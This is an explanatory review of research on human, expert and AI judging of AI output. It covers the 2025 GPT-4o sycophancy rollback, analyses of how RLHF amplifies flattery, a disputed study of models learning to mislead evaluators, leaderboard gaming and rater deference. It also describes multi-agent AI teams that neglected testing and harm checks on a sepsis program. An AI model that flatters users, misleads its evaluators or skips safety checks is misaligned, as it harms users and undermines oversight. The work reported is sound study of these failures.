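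Other studies found that AI judges agreed with experts more than lay people did. In the study by Chi and colleagues, the AI judges matched the trained raters well but agreed less with the lay raters, with a kappa of only 0.30 to 0.42. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the median kappa between the experts and an AI judge was 0.60, about the same as among the experts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared AI models and crowd workers with the human coders of 14 earlier papers. In 11 of those papers, the AI models came closer to the coders than the crowd workers did.

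The instructions may explain the difference. In these three studies, the AI judges looked for specific features of a text, while Jha and Szymanski and colleagues asked for an overall preference. An AI judge may apply a precise definition much as an expert would, but without one, its judgments may match popular taste instead. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving the same AI judge both kinds of instruction for the same answers.

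However, definitions don't make AI judges reliable on every task. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), AI judges did little better than chance at distinguishing complete medical answers from ones that left out something important. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on a sample of 50 answers.

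### Why these rates don't compare with court rates

Lay and expert pairs in MultiPref gave the same label in 76.4% of the comparisons Jha focused on. This is close to the rate at which American judges and juries agreed in criminal trials (75% to 78%), but the similarity means very little.

Chance alone would produce about 61% agreement between judge and jury in Kalven and Zeisel's trials, but only 33% between raters who choose among three equally common labels. If the labels are equally common, 76.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.65, well above the 0.43 for judges and juries. But the 76.4% excludes the 72.4% of comparisons in which at least one pair split. Less than 9% of trials ended in a hung jury, the closest equivalent to a split pair.

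Base rates distort the comparison even when there are only two options. The physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* agreed 77.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as judges and juries, but they judged that the answer met the criterion in 77% of their ratings. Two physicians who each said yes at random 77% of the time would agree about 65% of the time, so kappa is only about 0.36. Developers can change the base rate by choosing harder or easier answers to rate.

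Jurors also deliberate, which usually produces a verdict even after a closely split first vote. The raters in these studies worked alone, so their disagreements stayed in the data. If MultiPref's raters had discussed each comparison within their own group, many of the splits would probably have disappeared, but the two groups might have ended up closer together or further apart.

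## What goes wrong when one group's judgement steers an AI system?

When lay raters and experts prefer different answers, a developer who follows only one group builds that group's weaknesses into the system. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that test users had liked but some of its own specialists had doubted. The company withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Raters usually prefer flattery only slightly, but training can turn that preference into a strong tendency. Leaving the decision to specialists also has drawbacks, though the evidence for them is less direct.

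### The update that flattered its users

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it with several reward signals, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the thumbs signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

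Each change had looked good on its own. The combined version did well in OpenAI's standard tests and then in an A/B test, which compared a small number of users given the new version with people using the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

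Specialists in the model's behaviour also talked to it, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or praising people at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh a sense that something was wrong against good test results. It released the update because the test users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

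The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, so the restored version also had the fault.

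In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, OpenAI suggested more cautiously that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the shift worse.

OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase for volunteers. Before the change, the testers were much like South Korea's advisory jurors, whose verdict the judge may set aside. They are now closer to Japan's professional judges, who can block a conviction, but OpenAI's management still decides whether a tester's doubt is serious enough to stop a release.

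### What one case can show

The episode shows that user data can look good while a model has a fault that specialists sense and many users soon reject. Ordinary users exposed the fault within two days, so the experts were not simply right and the crowd wrong. The test users and the people who complained were partly judging different things, since someone can enjoy a compliment in one answer and still dislike an assistant that praises everything. The "expert testers" were also OpenAI's own model designers, so the case is little evidence of how psychologists or other outside professionals would have done.

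It also does not show how often such doubts are justified. As an invented example, suppose testers feel uneasy about 20 of 100 updates, and five of the 100 have a serious fault, including four of the 20. Blocking all 20 would stop four of the five faulty updates, but also 16 with no serious fault. The real numbers would have to come from a developer's records of all its releases, including those where testers had doubts and nothing went wrong.

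More generally, average user ratings can hide serious harm to a small number of people. After a later release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 people would include about seven such users, and the average rating would hardly change even if the new version seriously harmed all seven. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though it's unclear from such reports how many of the crises the chatbot caused.

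### How training enlarges a small preference

Raters can reward only what they notice. They can see at a glance whether an answer agrees with them, sounds confident and is neatly laid out, but finding a false statement may take an hour of checking. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training on such ratings can make a model more sycophantic.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the untrained system agrees with the mistake in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Raters slightly prefer the agreeing answers, so the reward model gives these a lead of d points. If all agreeing answers score alike and all corrections score alike, the general result of Shapira and colleagues reduces to

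odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(βd)

Here β measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores. It is large if the developer lets training move the system far from where it started. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 55% preference for the agreeing answer gives it a lead of 0.20 points, and a 60% preference gives 0.41.

| Raters prefer the agreeing answer | Before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
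|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 30% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| 55% of the time | 30% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% of the time | 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

A crowd that is almost evenly divided can thus produce a system that agrees with the mistake most of the time. The same process favours honesty if raters slightly prefer corrections. Collecting more ratings doesn't fix this or any other bias in the whole pool of raters.

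Raters who strongly reject blatant flattery offer only limited protection against subtler flattery. Suppose the system has ten equally likely ways of agreeing with the mistake. Nine are subtle, and raters prefer each of them to the correction 55% of the time. The tenth is so fawning that raters prefer it only 5% of the time. On average the agreeing answers score lower than the correction, so very light training makes agreement rarer. But harder training mostly eliminates the fawning answer. At β = 5 the system agrees with the mistake about half the time, always in one of the nine subtle ways.

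Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then had the models score them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers drew several answers to one of these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common as they drew more answers. On the remaining questions, where the corrections scored higher, agreement became rarer.

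This experiment measured reward models, not the people whose ratings had trained them. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is worst when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may believe the mistake in the question. If they are right, thumbs-up data from users would be riskier than ratings from hired strangers. Randomly assigning people to rate answers to either their own questions or someone else's would test this.

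### How much flattery do people reward?

Preference data contain less flattery than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but did not differ on two other measures, including whether they accepted the user's framing of the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three other preference datasets and took into account whether the user was right. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

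Some of this validation is good manners. In four studies, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people viewed an excited tone positively, but not obsequiousness. A developer who trained raters to mark down every friendly phrase would remove something people reasonably like.

People may misjudge how flattery affects them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about personal conflicts as better, trusted them more and were more likely to want to use the system again. Those answers also left them more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. A thumbs-up rating would have recorded their satisfaction but missed these effects.

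A reward model can also exaggerate its raters' preferences. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers so that they differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or flattery. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36). In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have learned general rules from such small imbalances, and for jargon and vagueness their choices contradicted the human majority more than half the time.

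Flattery was an exception, since the reward models favoured it about as much as people did. But the AI judges in the same study, including GPT-4o, chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a developer can't assume that replacing the crowd with an AI judge removes the crowd's weaknesses.

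Companies can predict quite accurately what users will like, which gives them a reason to train AI systems for it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on users' "Love" reactions. Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with how often users gave that reaction. The paper still recommends combining the model with separate checks on factuality and safety, because on its own it would mainly reward a positive tone.

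### Do systems learn to make mistakes convincing?

Flattery matters more when people can't recognise wrong answers, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback made wrong answers harder to recognise. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After training, the systems were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved their answers more often. In one version of the story task, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers after training, up from 41% before.

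Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model in the story task was never given the story. The system in training was given only a short opening excerpt, which in about 86% to 88% of examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. The system could not learn to answer correctly from this, so it learned to give answers that sounded correct.

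When Chandna and colleagues used the full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared. They repeated only one of the three set-ups, without the human evaluators. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and think misleading behaviour has already appeared in products that learn from user feedback.

A judge who has not seen the file depends on how persuasive the speaker is, a problem German lay judges know well. The reward model in the corrected experiment had the same problem because it had not been given the story. This implies that raters, human or not, need the source material before a developer trains on their verdicts.

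### Public rankings

Ranking sites let anyone send a request to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. Developers compete for high rankings, which gives them a reason to please voters even when doing so doesn't make the answers more accurate.

On Arena, the best-known of these sites, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, according to Arena's own analysis. This doesn't prove that tone won the votes, since better models may also give more cheerful answers. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that its answers were longer and more engaging than those of the version Meta released to the public. The public version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025). In a statement reproduced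 by Willison (2025), the site criticised Meta for not making it clearer that it had customised its entry for human preference. The 30-place gap overstates the difference between the two versions, because many models have nearly the same score.

Developers can also gain by entering many versions and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck matters, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

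The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulations, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replied that the spread of scores in those simulations was chosen arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The margins of error in the double entry, about 20 points either way, allow a rough check. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high through luck alone. It would then appear to beat an equal model 53% of the time, a tiny difference but enough to gain several places.

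Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several private versions, but a score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the score, but they can't remove an advantage that comes from suiting voters' tastes, because the new voters have much the same tastes as the old ones.

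It is unclear whether adjusting scores for style helps. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a ranking site run by the French government. Answers with more bold text and a more varied vocabulary won more often. Adjusting for these and other features of presentation moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but the study did not show that the adjusted ranking matched independent tests of ability any better. A long answer may win because it is padded or because it is complete, and an adjustment for length penalises both. Zilinskas and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing both rankings.

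### When specialists decide alone

Specialists can miss a problem because they aren't looking for it. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of the first warnings came from users, who emailed Altman and other managers in March about their extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and a competitor, Anthropic, had built such a test in 2022.

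Specialists may also choose something safer than users want. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, validated users less and challenged delusions more. Psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and Altman announced that the chatbot could be friendlier again.

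This is weak evidence that the specialists had been too strict. Nobody published how many users objected, and people attached to a flattering chatbot will miss it whether or not it was good for them. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, as an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Data from some of the studies of lay and expert ratings hint at the same problem. Physicians tended to give higher scores to ChatGPT answers that lay people found harder to understand, so a developer who trained a model only on physicians' scores might get correct advice that patients can't understand. If a developer had hired only the psychiatrist who wanted explicit reminders that the user was talking to an AI, nearly every answer might now include one. But neither study tested how lay people judged a rule written by experts alone, so both of these outcomes are inferences.

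Court research suggests that the risk of public blame might make experts too strict. Newspapers could blame London's professional magistrates by name for a soft sentence, and staff at an AI company may face similar pressure if a harmful answer makes headlines and a needless refusal does not. To check whether its experts are too strict, a developer could show lay raters a random sample of the answers that the experts' rules block, along with the experts' reasons. If most lay raters would still allow an answer, the experts should have to explain what harm they expect from it.

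## Do people who rate AI output defer to experts and machines?

People who check AI output often accept wrong suggestions from an AI system, especially if the system gives reasons or a confidence score. It is hard to tell how much of this is deference, because a rater who accepts an error may trust the machine too much or may not know the right answer. It is even less clear whether lay raters defer to human experts, as status characteristics theory would predict.

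### Checking a machine's figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 American crowdworkers to check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a suggested figure, and judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Experts had already established the right answers, and every screen showed the rules for finding them.

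| Error in the suggestion | Raters who caught it | Raters who left it standing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits, such as two swapped | 82% | 18% |
| Figure from the wrong year or type of emissions | about 77% | about 23% |
| Figure that broke the rules | 31% | 69% |

Nobody did the task without suggestions, so we can't tell whether the apparent deference in the last row is real. The raters may instead not have understood the rules, as one table suggests. The AI's suggested figure for that table was right, but recognising this took knowledge of two methods of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of raters accepted it. Raters who simply trusted the AI would have accepted it.

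Half the raters, chosen at random, had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also made no measurable difference.

Payment for performance had no consistent effect either. Half the raters could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of £1.95 if they were among the most accurate tenth. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, and a bonus doesn't help raters who don't understand the rules.

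Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the raters had answered a short survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI favourably left more errors uncorrected and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

The design favoured the sceptics, because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong. At that rate, a rater who catches an extra 10% of the errors can wrongly reject up to an extra 13% of the correct suggestions without losing accuracy overall. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong, the limit would be about 0.5%. A developer whose AI system is usually right could therefore lose accuracy by hiring only sceptics.

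### When there is no right answer

Many ratings of AI output have no answer key, and suggestions can change these ratings a great deal. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme. In the main part of the study, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York.

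Without help, the majority of raters chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 picked. Among raters who saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%. In one of these groups, the number of excerpts labeled with the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from four to 19.

The share was similarly high whether or not the screen labeled the suggestions as coming from AI, which makes it less likely that raters followed them out of respect for AI in particular. But raters who saw no source may have thought the suggestions came from the researchers, who also have authority. Some raters may also have learned from the suggestions how to use a complicated list of themes.

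Whatever the cause, the resulting labels are a poor test of the AI system that suggested them. GPT-4's F1 score, which measures how well its labels matched the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the humans had seen its suggestions. Similarly, an AI judge could appear to agree with the crowd because the crowd had copied it.

### Evidence, reasons and verdicts

Raters can benefit from an AI system's research without seeing its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked lay raters whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. A second AI system searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to separate groups of raters. They focused on 280 sentences for which the system had low confidence and gave the right verdict only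 about 60% of the time.

Raters did best when they saw only search results and quotations. When the system's verdict, which they did not see, was right, they were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters (64.0% against 61.5%).

Raters who saw the system's reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Accuracy also fell when raters saw a wrong verdict with only a confidence score, but did not clearly fall when they saw a wrong verdict alone. Warnings that the system could be mistaken did not prevent these drops. Some raters who saw the reasoning may have believed bad reasons rather than deferred to the system, but the effect of the confidence score is closer to deference.

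The best form of help also changed with practice. In a later round, the unaided raters had become more accurate, and showing raters the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the full output with a confidence score now made them less accurate overall.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used questions about general knowledge, reading, and whether an AI system was behaving deceptively. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed lay raters its two most likely answers with explanations. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI's own answer was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

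Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. But raters with AI help did no worse than unaided raters, even where the AI was wrong, so the averages show a lack of benefit rather than harm. The results also pool all the tasks, so they can't show whether people defer when they judge deception.

### Seeing advice before or after judging

A rater who sees advice first may never form an independent opinion. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the timing of advice matters, using 70 American doctors who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the other answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise.

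| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after revising | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second.

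This does not show that advice should always come first, because the AI system scored at least as well alone as the doctors did with its help. Any order that made them follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. Although the researchers did not plant wrong advice, among doctors who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the analysis and rose in 52.

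An experiment with trainee teachers did include misleading advice. Trainees who assessed a teaching scenario before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to follow bad recommendations (*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*). The two results are compatible, since judging first may weaken the influence of both good and bad advice. Judging first seems better for oversight, because a reviewer's main job is to catch errors the adviser misses. It also leaves a record of the reviewer's independent view, and most mixed tribunals have no such record.

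### The wrong-advice test

Researchers can distinguish learning from deference by giving wrong advice on purpose. Courts could hardly do this to a real defendant, but a developer can do it with answers whose quality experts have already established:

1. Raters judge each answer alone and record their opinion.
2. They then see advice, which is right for some answers and wrong for others, chosen at random.
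3. They may revise their judgement.
4. The developer compares how often they switch to right advice and to wrong advice.

A control group that gets no advice shows how often raters change their minds anyway. Raters who mostly follow the right advice can tell it from wrong advice to some extent, while those who follow both equally often aren't telling them apart.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* included a condition in which participants saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted their own answer. They switched in 59% of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right, but in only 16% of those where they had been right and the AI was wrong. They may not have weighed the advice itself, since people are often surer of their correct answers and so less likely to change them. Overall performance was not significantly better than when participants saw the advice in another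 way.

Expertise only partly protects people from deferring to wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Each drop reflects both the loss of a helpful suggestion and the influence of a misleading one, so not all of it is deference.

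The basic test does not show why raters follow advice. A developer could measure the effect of an adviser's status by attributing the same advice to a doctor, an AI system or another lay rater, much as researchers could vary who presents an argument to lay judges. To measure learning, the developer could later give raters similar answers without advice. Only raters who had learned a rule, rather than just copied the advice, would do better on these than before.

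Deferring to a much more accurate adviser can reduce errors, as it can on a court bench. But a rater who always follows the adviser gives the developer no information beyond what the adviser already supplied. A test of oversight should therefore also count how many of the adviser's mistakes the raters catch.

### Lay raters and human experts

None of these experiments showed lay raters an expert's verdict and measured how often they abandoned their own. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) came closest. GPT-4o wrote short stories about disabled people, then GPT-4o and trained members of the disability community explained what was demeaning in them. More than 100 other disabled people compared the explanations and agreed equally with both sets. They preferred GPT-4o's for their consistency and accessible style but valued the emotional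 depth of the human ones.

This shows which explanations people like, but not whether an explanation changes their ratings or whether an expert's name makes it more persuasive. Jain and colleagues tested factual accuracy, and Xu and colleagues mixed deception with other subjects, so neither measured deference on judgements of AI behaviour alone, such as whether an answer is manipulative or too flattering.

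Using the court evidence to fill this gap would be risky. A crowdworker at home may find it easier to disagree because they don't have to contradict a judge across a table. But a crowdworker who depends on good reviews for future work may assume an expert's label is correct.

### Panels with AI members

AI members of a panel can also adopt other members' opinions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. The system was supposed to analyse the case independently, but in 48% of sampled cases its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when it had not seen the doctor's answers. Each figure comes from only 29 cases, but the difference is large. An AI member that has read the human members' opinions may therefore not provide an independent second opinion.

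Adding AI members to a team does not necessarily add more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep costs below a set limit. Meeting both goals was impossible, so they had to choose.

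With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most five for the remaining two. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, so a model's result on one task was a poor guide to its result on the other.

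Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group do less because the problem seems to be someone else's. In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice harm or try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task.

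Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either. Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better, but the results varied across models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with written safety requirements from the manager.

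These results may not carry over to human reviewers. No people took part, and all the agents ran on Claude models. The agents were building software in separate pieces, so they could all easily miss a fault in the whole, whereas members of a rating panel normally all see the same answer. The sepsis score also rewards treating more patients regardless of cost, so a higher score partly reflects a different choice between the two goals rather than better checking.

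A safety lead could make deference worse in a human panel, because lay members might leave the checking to the lead, much as many lay judges leave the questioning to the presiding judge. It might be safer to make the lead responsible for making sure someone checks the sources, but have the lead give an opinion last.

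## How have public judgement and expert review of AI been combined?

Most existing designs give the public and the experts separate jobs instead of having them discuss a case together. Some send each question to whichever rater suits it best. In others, experts write rules for other people to apply, or the public says what the rules should be. A company or its specialists nearly always make the final decision. The main exception is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts.

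### Sending each question to the right rater

Human ratings cost more than AI ratings, so a developer may want people to rate only the comparisons that an AI judge is likely to get wrong. Miranda and colleagues, who released MultiPref, trained a model to decide which comparisons should go to people and which to an AI model. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, also considered whose preferences the human ratings should capture. Their method works as follows:

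1. A small AI model estimates, for each person and each pair of answers, the probability p that this person prefers answer A.
2. Three larger models make the same estimate, and q is their average.
3. If q is right, the expected error of the small model's label is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².
4. The method asks for a human label where this error is largest. It gives extra weight to people whose preferences the AI labels represent badly, and to any group the developer wants to favour.
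5. The developer trains the system on the human labels for these comparisons and on AI labels for the rest.

If the small model gives a 90% probability that someone prefers A and the larger models give 30%, the expected error is 0.57. If the larger models also give 90%, it is 0.09. If the small model gives 50%, the expected error is 0.25 whatever probability the larger models give. The method therefore prioritises confident labels that the larger models contradict over labels the small model is unsure about.

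With human labels for 20% of the comparisons, the method achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that labelling all of them would have brought. Picking the comparisons where the small model's confidence was lowest achieved only 40% to 49%. These percentages exaggerate the differences, since the method beat an established alternative by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. The "human" labels were synthetic preferences of invented people, so the results may not hold for real raters.

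Doubling the weight of one-tenth of the invented people gave them more than a third of the human labels and somewhat disadvantaged everyone else. But in the two regions where Ding and colleagues compared several weightings after training, the choice of weighting changed the results by at most 0.13 points and mattered less than picking the right comparisons.

These methods choose between people and AI models, not between lay raters and experts. The German hate-speech study by Hakimi and colleagues gives a rough idea of what routing between lay raters and experts could achieve. Its percentages imply that the lay raters disagreed among themselves on 39 of the 120 comments the expert checked. If the expert had checked only those 39, about a third of the total, this would have revealed 11 of the 14 disagreements between the expert and the lay majority. Checking a random third would have revealed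 four or five.

The other three disagreements were about comments on which the lay raters were unanimous, so this kind of routing would miss them. In AI oversight, such cases could be the more dangerous ones, for example if every lay rater believes the same invented legal precedent. A developer could guard against this by also sending the expert a small random sample of unanimous cases.

Sometimes an expert can label only part of the data, and the developer must decide who labels the rest. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes having an AI model and several non-experts label the expert's part too, then checking whether the model matches the expert more closely than the non-experts do. The test treats the expert's labels as correct, so it can't detect the expert's mistakes.

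When raters disagree about a case, sending it to an expert makes sense only if the expert can settle it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers about problems with labelled data. They distinguish five sources of these problems: error, ambiguity, questions that nobody can answer, subjectivity, and the identity of the raters. An expert can correct an error. If the instructions are ambiguous, rewriting them is better, and if the question is subjective, the expert may only add another opinion.

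### Experts write the rules and AI models apply them

Experts can use disagreement to find which rules need rewriting. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this on a codebook, a written list of labels with rules for applying them. The codebook sorted tutors' remarks in mathematics lessons into 29 types, such as different ways of helping a student. Two education experts had spent six months improving it, labelling remarks separately each week and then discussing their disagreements.

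The researchers went back to the earliest version and had six AI models from different companies use it to label 6,595 new remarks. For each remark they calculated

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ 6

where p is the share of the models that chose a given label, and the sum runs over all labels chosen. D is 0 if all six models agree, 0.39 if they split evenly between two labels, and 1 if each chooses a different label. A high value suggests that the codebook is unclear.

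The experts then used the disputed remarks to give advice in three ways, and an AI model revised the codebook based on that advice. To test each version, the six models applied it to 4,032 other remarks that the experts had already labelled.

| Version of the codebook | Time per expert | Match with the experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | | 53.4% |
| AI revision without experts | None | 53.1% |
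| Experts edited the AI's proposed rules | 0.9 hours | 53.7% at best |
| Experts answered questions about unclear rules | 3.0 hours | 60.5% at best |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and explained why | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | Six months of work | 57.8% |

Editing the AI's proposals hardly helped. The proposals were guesses about where to draw the line between two labels, and the experts may have left plausible guesses unchanged. When they labelled remarks themselves, they did not see the models' answers, so they had to form their own view. This fits the evidence that people who judge before seeing advice are less likely to follow bad advice. But labelling was the last of the three tasks, and the experts may have improved with practice.

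Three hours of expert time can't replace six months, because the two experts could draw on what they had learned from the finished six-month project. Their final codebook may also have been at a disadvantage, because people wrote it and AI models may more easily follow rules written by another AI model. A fairer test would have the same AI model rewrite the final codebook too. The study covers only one project with two experts.

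No lay people took part, but the method should also work with lay raters. Revolt, an earlier system that He and colleagues mention, used disagreements between crowd workers to sharpen definitions. A developer could find answers that lay raters disagree about, ask experts to decide those cases and explain why, and add the explanations to the rating guidelines. This would be similar to a judge rewriting the standard jury instructions after learning what confused earlier juries.

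### Juries for online disputes

In 2020 Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang proposed digital juries, modelled on trial juries, to decide whether a social media company should remove a post or take other action. They tried the idea with 82 people in groups of six. Some jurors voted without communicating, while others talked in a chatroom for at least four minutes before voting. Participants also saw cases in which the company announced its decision and reasons without a jury.

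Participants considered the juries more legitimate, trustworthy and fair than the company's usual process, but not more effective. Most (55%) thought the process without user input was the worst of the three. Participants disagreed about whether a jury's decision should be binding or only advisory.

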